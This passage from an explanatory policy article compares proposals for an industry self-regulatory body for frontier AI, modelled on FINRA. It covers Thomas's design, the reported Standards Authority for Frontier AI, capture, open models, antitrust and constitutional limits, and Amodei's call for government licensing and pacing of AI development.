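| By 14 July | Hassabis publishes a plan | Published essay |
| By 20 July | The White House reviews a Treasury-backed proposal | Unnamed sources |
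| By September | The draft executive order stalls | Unnamed sources |
| 15 September | OpenAI confirms its work with Google and Anthropic | Company statement |
| 24 September | Plan for a body without government oversight | Unnamed sources |

### Thomas's design

Hassabis and the Treasury left most of the institutional details open. Thomas filled many of them in that July.

Any company with a model trained using at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations would have to join, a threshold that only a handful of models on the market then met. The amount of computing used in training is a crude measure of danger because it doesn't show what a model can do, so the supervisor would eventually replace it with a test of capability. The supervisor could also designate companies that had plainly acted to stay below the threshold. Thomas would not let the body itself make these decisions, because existing members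 would be tempted to set the membership rules to suit themselves.

In the April article, Thomas wanted every member company to have a seat on the board. By July, Thomas preferred that companies elect a smaller number of industry governors, with independent governors outnumbering them by two or three. The change makes sense because giving every company a seat could make the board large. If a dozen developers joined, the board would need 14 or 15 independent governors to outnumber them by that margin, for a total of 26 or 27. FINRA's board has 22 governors, 12 public and 10 from the industry.

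A self-regulator has little reason to write more rules than the law demands. Under Thomas's plan, the supervisor could request a rule on a given subject by a deadline, then write the rule itself if the response was inadequate. Existing agencies have parts of this power. The federal energy regulator can order the electricity industry's standards body to address a subject but cannot penalise a poor answer, while the SEC can rewrite FINRA's rules directly. Thomas expects the threat to be enough in most cases, because companies would rather draft a rule themselves than have the supervisor impose one.

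The April article follows a hypothetical model through the process. The model scores above a set level on a test of biological risk, so its developer has to run further tests and submit the results before release. If the results are inadequate, the developer must add safeguards or withhold the model. If the developer releases it anyway, the body can suspend the model and impose a fine with the force of federal law. If the body fails to act, the supervisor can go to court.

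The July version would extend the tests to models that a company uses only internally. Enforcement staff, separate from the people who design the tests, would audit developers' work from the selection of training data to monitoring after release. A developer that disputed a finding would first try to settle. It could then appeal a formal decision to the board, the supervisor and a federal court, in that order.

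Thomas would fund the body with a levy on companies that sell computing power, who would pass the cost on to their customers. That would make it hard for one developer to threaten the body's budget, in the way the audit profession once threatened its oversight board's. The body would need a large budget, since Thomas puts the pay of a good AI engineer at roughly $1 million a year.

Choosing a supervisor is harder. The SEC knows how to oversee self-regulatory bodies but lacks the expertise and security clearances to judge whether a model could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Thomas would build on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. CAISI has the right expertise, but Kahn reports that its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months, and that the administration had replaced its first choice for the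 job because he once worked for Anthropic.

The full design needs an act of Congress. Thomas suggests that in the meantime the president could sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers under the Defense Production Act, a law that can exempt such agreements from antitrust liability. Federal agencies could then buy AI only from companies that followed the agreed standards.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

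OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body that grew out of Hassabis's proposal, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* cited unnamed sources who said the companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. It was tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

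In the plan 李 describes, the Standards Authority would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, spell out how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary commitments, and certify independent auditors. The working group had not decided whether the Authority should test models itself. Some members thought CAISI lacked the resources for increasingly complex tests, but a second testing body might duplicate its work.

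The working group was also discussing who might lead the body. The names included Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden. Possible science advisers included Beth Barnes, the founder of the testing organisation METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation and advises CAISI. The group had not formally approached some of the people on its list. Christiano's roles show how hard it would be to find experts with no ties to the companies or the government.

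| Feature | FINRA | Thomas's design | Standards Authority, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for brokers | Compulsory above a threshold | Undecided |
| Who decides which developers or firms it covers? | Congress and the SEC | The supervisor | The Authority, through its own benchmarks |
| Board | Independent majority | Independent majority | Not reported |
| Government approval of rules | Yes | Yes, and the supervisor can write rules | No |
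| Checks | Its own examiners | Its own staff | Certified outside auditors, and possibly its own tests |
| Penalties | Fines, suspensions and bars | Fines and suspension of models | Not specified |
| Final appeal | Federal court | Federal court | Not reported |

The plan keeps FINRA's central idea of common standards set by a body close to the industry, and adds certified auditors. It drops the supervisor and the legal force that comes with one. OpenAI has confirmed that the project exists and where the idea came from. Everything else in the last column comes from unnamed sources, so some of the gaps may only reflect what those people chose to tell reporters.

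Companies could agree by contract to accept fines or delays from the Standards Authority, a private body. But nobody has reported such an agreement, and a company that had not signed one could freely release a model that failed the biological tests in Thomas's example. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio raised a similar objection to Hassabis's plan in July. He understood the practical case for starting with volunteers but wanted "a clear and precise roadmap" to compulsory rules, along with independent audits. The September plan includes auditors, but no such roadmap is publicly known.

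The three companies do not seem to have announced a launch by early December, though the White House accord also commits them to meet regularly to set standards. In October the British government's AI Security Institute offered, in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), to help developers work out voluntary good practice that might later inform formal standards.

The accord's signatories must engage outside auditors by 31 December, perhaps before the Standards Authority exists to certify any. If the Authority then writes a certification standard that the companies' chosen auditors already meet, certification will add little.

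### Would the industry capture it?

FINRA's own record has drawn criticism. Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of favouring the brokerage firms that fund it over the investors it should protect. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, said its fines were so low that some large firms found it cheaper to pay one from time to time than to comply. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk firms as "restricted" but did not use it in the first year, although SLCG Economic Consulting thought at least 13 firms deserved the label. SLCG advises on securities litigation, so it has some interest in finding fault with brokers, but Bennett had no obvious reason to criticise a department he had led.

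Thomas accepts that capture is a danger but replies that every kind of regulation faces it, including the present arrangement, in which companies lobby in private. FINRA has to watch thousands of firms, where a fraudster like Bernie Madoff could hide. An AI body would have perhaps a dozen members, and the public and the supervisor could watch each of them closely. Thomas also expects members to demand strict enforcement against one another, because any rule will cost some companies more than their rivals.

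That last argument is doubtful. Large audit firms were also rivals, yet none ever failed a review when they reviewed each other before 2002. A company that expects its own inspection next year has a reason to go easy on a competitor this year. Having few members makes companies easier to watch, but it also makes it easier for them to reach an understanding that they will go easy on each other.

Independent governors are a better safeguard, though Thomas's method of choosing them weakens it. Thomas wants governors whom the industry respects, so a candidate would need a majority of the industry governors as well as a majority of the sitting independents. On a board with ten industry governors, any five could keep out a critic they feared, even if every independent supported that candidate.

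Most of these replies apply to the Standards Authority only if its founders adopt some version of both a supervisor and an independent majority.

### Smaller companies and open models

Two days before OpenAI confirmed the talks, Aidan Gomez, who heads the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He objected to who would write the guardrails for AI and whose interests they would protect, rather than to the guardrails themselves. 李 reports that people in the industry shared this worry, fearing that the Standards Authority would exclude some competitors, particularly developers of open models, from setting standards.

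Thomas replies that compliance costs would hardly deter anyone who could afford the billions of dollars in computing that a frontier model already requires. New companies and their investors could also object to an unfair rule during public comment. This reply is fairly convincing for a well-funded start-up that sells access to its own model, though it assumes the threshold stays high.

A standards body modelled on FINRA works less well for open models. Once a developer has published a model's weights, other people can remove its safeguards, and the developer can't recall it. A rule that required companies to monitor every user or be able to withdraw a model would in effect ban open release, even if it cost little to follow. Hassabis would have the open-source community represented on the board. Under Thomas's design, companies that deploy open models would stay outside the body and answer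 to the supervisor. The supervisor could keep a register of approved open models, tested at public expense, and a company deploying one would have to attest that it had not weakened the safeguards.

Foreign developers would also have to follow the rules without a vote. Thomas argues that foreign staff could not get the security clearances needed for sensitive tests, and that Congress would never let a Chinese company help write American rules. Cohere would be excluded from voting too, although these reasons fit a Canadian company less well.

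The reported plan for the Standards Authority also has the opposite weakness. 李 writes that Meta and many open-model developers were not expected to be in the first round of assessments, though they could come under the standards later if their models were capable enough. Leaving them out spares them the cost, but members would then compete with Meta while following rules that Meta did not. Thomas designed compulsory membership to solve this problem.

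### Antitrust law

Competitors who agree to keep a product off the market may be breaking antitrust law, even if they think the product is dangerous. Agreeing on how to test a model is unlikely to cause legal trouble, since industries routinely write technical standards, but it is riskier to agree to delay releases or to refuse business to a developer that fails an audit.

FINRA can coordinate rival firms without antitrust liability in large part because the SEC supervises it. The New York Stock Exchange once ordered its members to cut their direct telephone lines to a Dallas broker who was not a member, and refused to explain why. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the Supreme Court let the broker's antitrust claim go ahead, largely because the SEC had no power to review the exchange's action. The SEC gained that kind of power in 1975. The Supreme Court followed similar reasoning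 when it refused to exempt North Carolina's unsupervised dental board from antitrust law.

Supervision by the brokers' own association, FINRA's predecessor, didn't always protect customers. In 1994 a scandal broke over Nasdaq dealers who had kept their profit on each trade high by avoiding prices that ended in odd eighths of a dollar. The SEC afterwards required more varied governing boards, with seats for the public.

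Thomas would have Congress exempt cooperation on safety from antitrust law. The Standards Authority's founders have no reported exemption, so they may avoid the strictest measures on their lawyers' advice. A body without a supervisor is therefore less able to restrain its members, whether or not they want it to.

### How much control should the government have?

American constitutional law limits Congress's power to let a private body make binding rules. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, such rules can't take effect unless a government agency approves them, and some courts also expect the agency to be able to change them. In November 2022 a federal appeals court struck down the law behind a new national authority for horse racing because the Federal Trade Commission could not modify the authority's rules. Congress gave the agency that power within weeks. Enforcement raises the same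 problem, and in 2024 another appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision.

Thomas's design satisfies the doctrine by letting the supervisor edit rules, enforce them directly and hear appeals. The doctrine does not apply to the Standards Authority, because a voluntary body exercises no legal power. If Congress later made the Authority's standards compulsory, it would also have to add a supervisor with real authority, which the companies left out of their plan.

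These powers can also be abused. The president can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will, so a supervisor's attitude will change with each administration. Thomas tries to protect the body by giving governors staggered terms of more than four years and letting only the board remove them. The supervisor could make edits only on listed subjects and would have to give reasons that a court could review. The SEC has no such limits with the board that oversees auditors, and replaced most of that board's members in 2026.

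FINRA should worry people who like self-regulation because it keeps the government out. Exchanges began by governing themselves. Congress put the SEC over them in 1934 and strengthened its powers in 1975, and after the Nasdaq scandal the SEC told self-regulators who should sit on their boards. An AI body might likewise start with voluntary tests and become an arm of the state without Congress ever openly debating it. The history supports this prediction, but it doesn't necessarily show that government involvement is bad, because the government often stepped in after members had used their freedom to overcharge customers.

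This helps explain why some opponents of a federal AI regulator prefer weaker arrangements. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, Cato Institute, 2026) called the voluntary White House accord in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, but noted that it left questions open. *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (Gadinis, 2026) argued for independent standards and audits instead of a regulator that the White House controls. Thomas's supervisor would be open to the same objection, though its orders would at least be public and subject to appeal, unlike the negotiations over Fable 5.

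### Amodei's alternative

Anthropic is helping to plan the Standards Authority, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the government to have the final say. In June, he asked for governments to have the power to stop dangerous systems (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants governments to have the power to block 'dangerous'*). He went further in September, calling for developers to improve their models more slowly (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*).

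A sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, followed on 30 November. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out what Amodei wants the law to require:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, would test every frontier model. The government could block its release, its training or its use inside the company, under a defined procedure.
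- Outside evaluators would work within each company with roughly the access of an employee.
- A "speed limit" would prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement, perhaps through a waiting period before a new model could help build the next.
- The law would moderate the pace of progress across the industry.

The testers would hold the licences, and developers would in effect need a certificate for each model. No company's staff would need a personal licence to practise.

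Amodei wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", because a single company's defection could put the public at risk even if all the others were careful. The Standards Authority has the same weakness as long as membership is optional. Amodei objected to self-regulation only as a complete solution, so Anthropic can consistently hold his view and support the Authority as part of a solution.

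Despite their different labels, Amodei's plan and Thomas's both need legislation, cover every frontier developer, apply to models inside the company and let someone stop a release. They differ mainly in who writes the rules. Thomas would have the industry draft them and the government approve them. Amodei would also regulate the speed of progress, which Thomas's design does not directly address.

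Anthropic has adopted some of these measures on its own. It now waits 14 days after training a model before using it to help improve future ones, and it postponed training its next model from November to January to work on security and alignment. These delays are a disadvantage in a fast-moving market, but Anthropic can abandon the measures as it abandoned its earlier promise to pause.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to the September essay, Karpf (2026) questioned whether Amodei should have so much influence over the answer. Anthropic was ahead in the race at the time and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown could help the leader keep its position, so the suspicion is reasonable. It is a weaker objection to the November plan, which would give the government the power to block models, including Anthropic's.

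The plan has few prominent supporters so far. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes an unenthusiastic reception outside Anthropic. Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority. Shobita Parthasarathy, a public policy professor at the University of Michigan, told Stanton that some Republicans might work with them. Steven Cohen of Columbia University expects the Trump administration to veto any regulation that passes, which Congress could override only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. If Cohen is right and the companies keep to their timetable, the Standards Authority will open well before any federal law gives it a supervisor.
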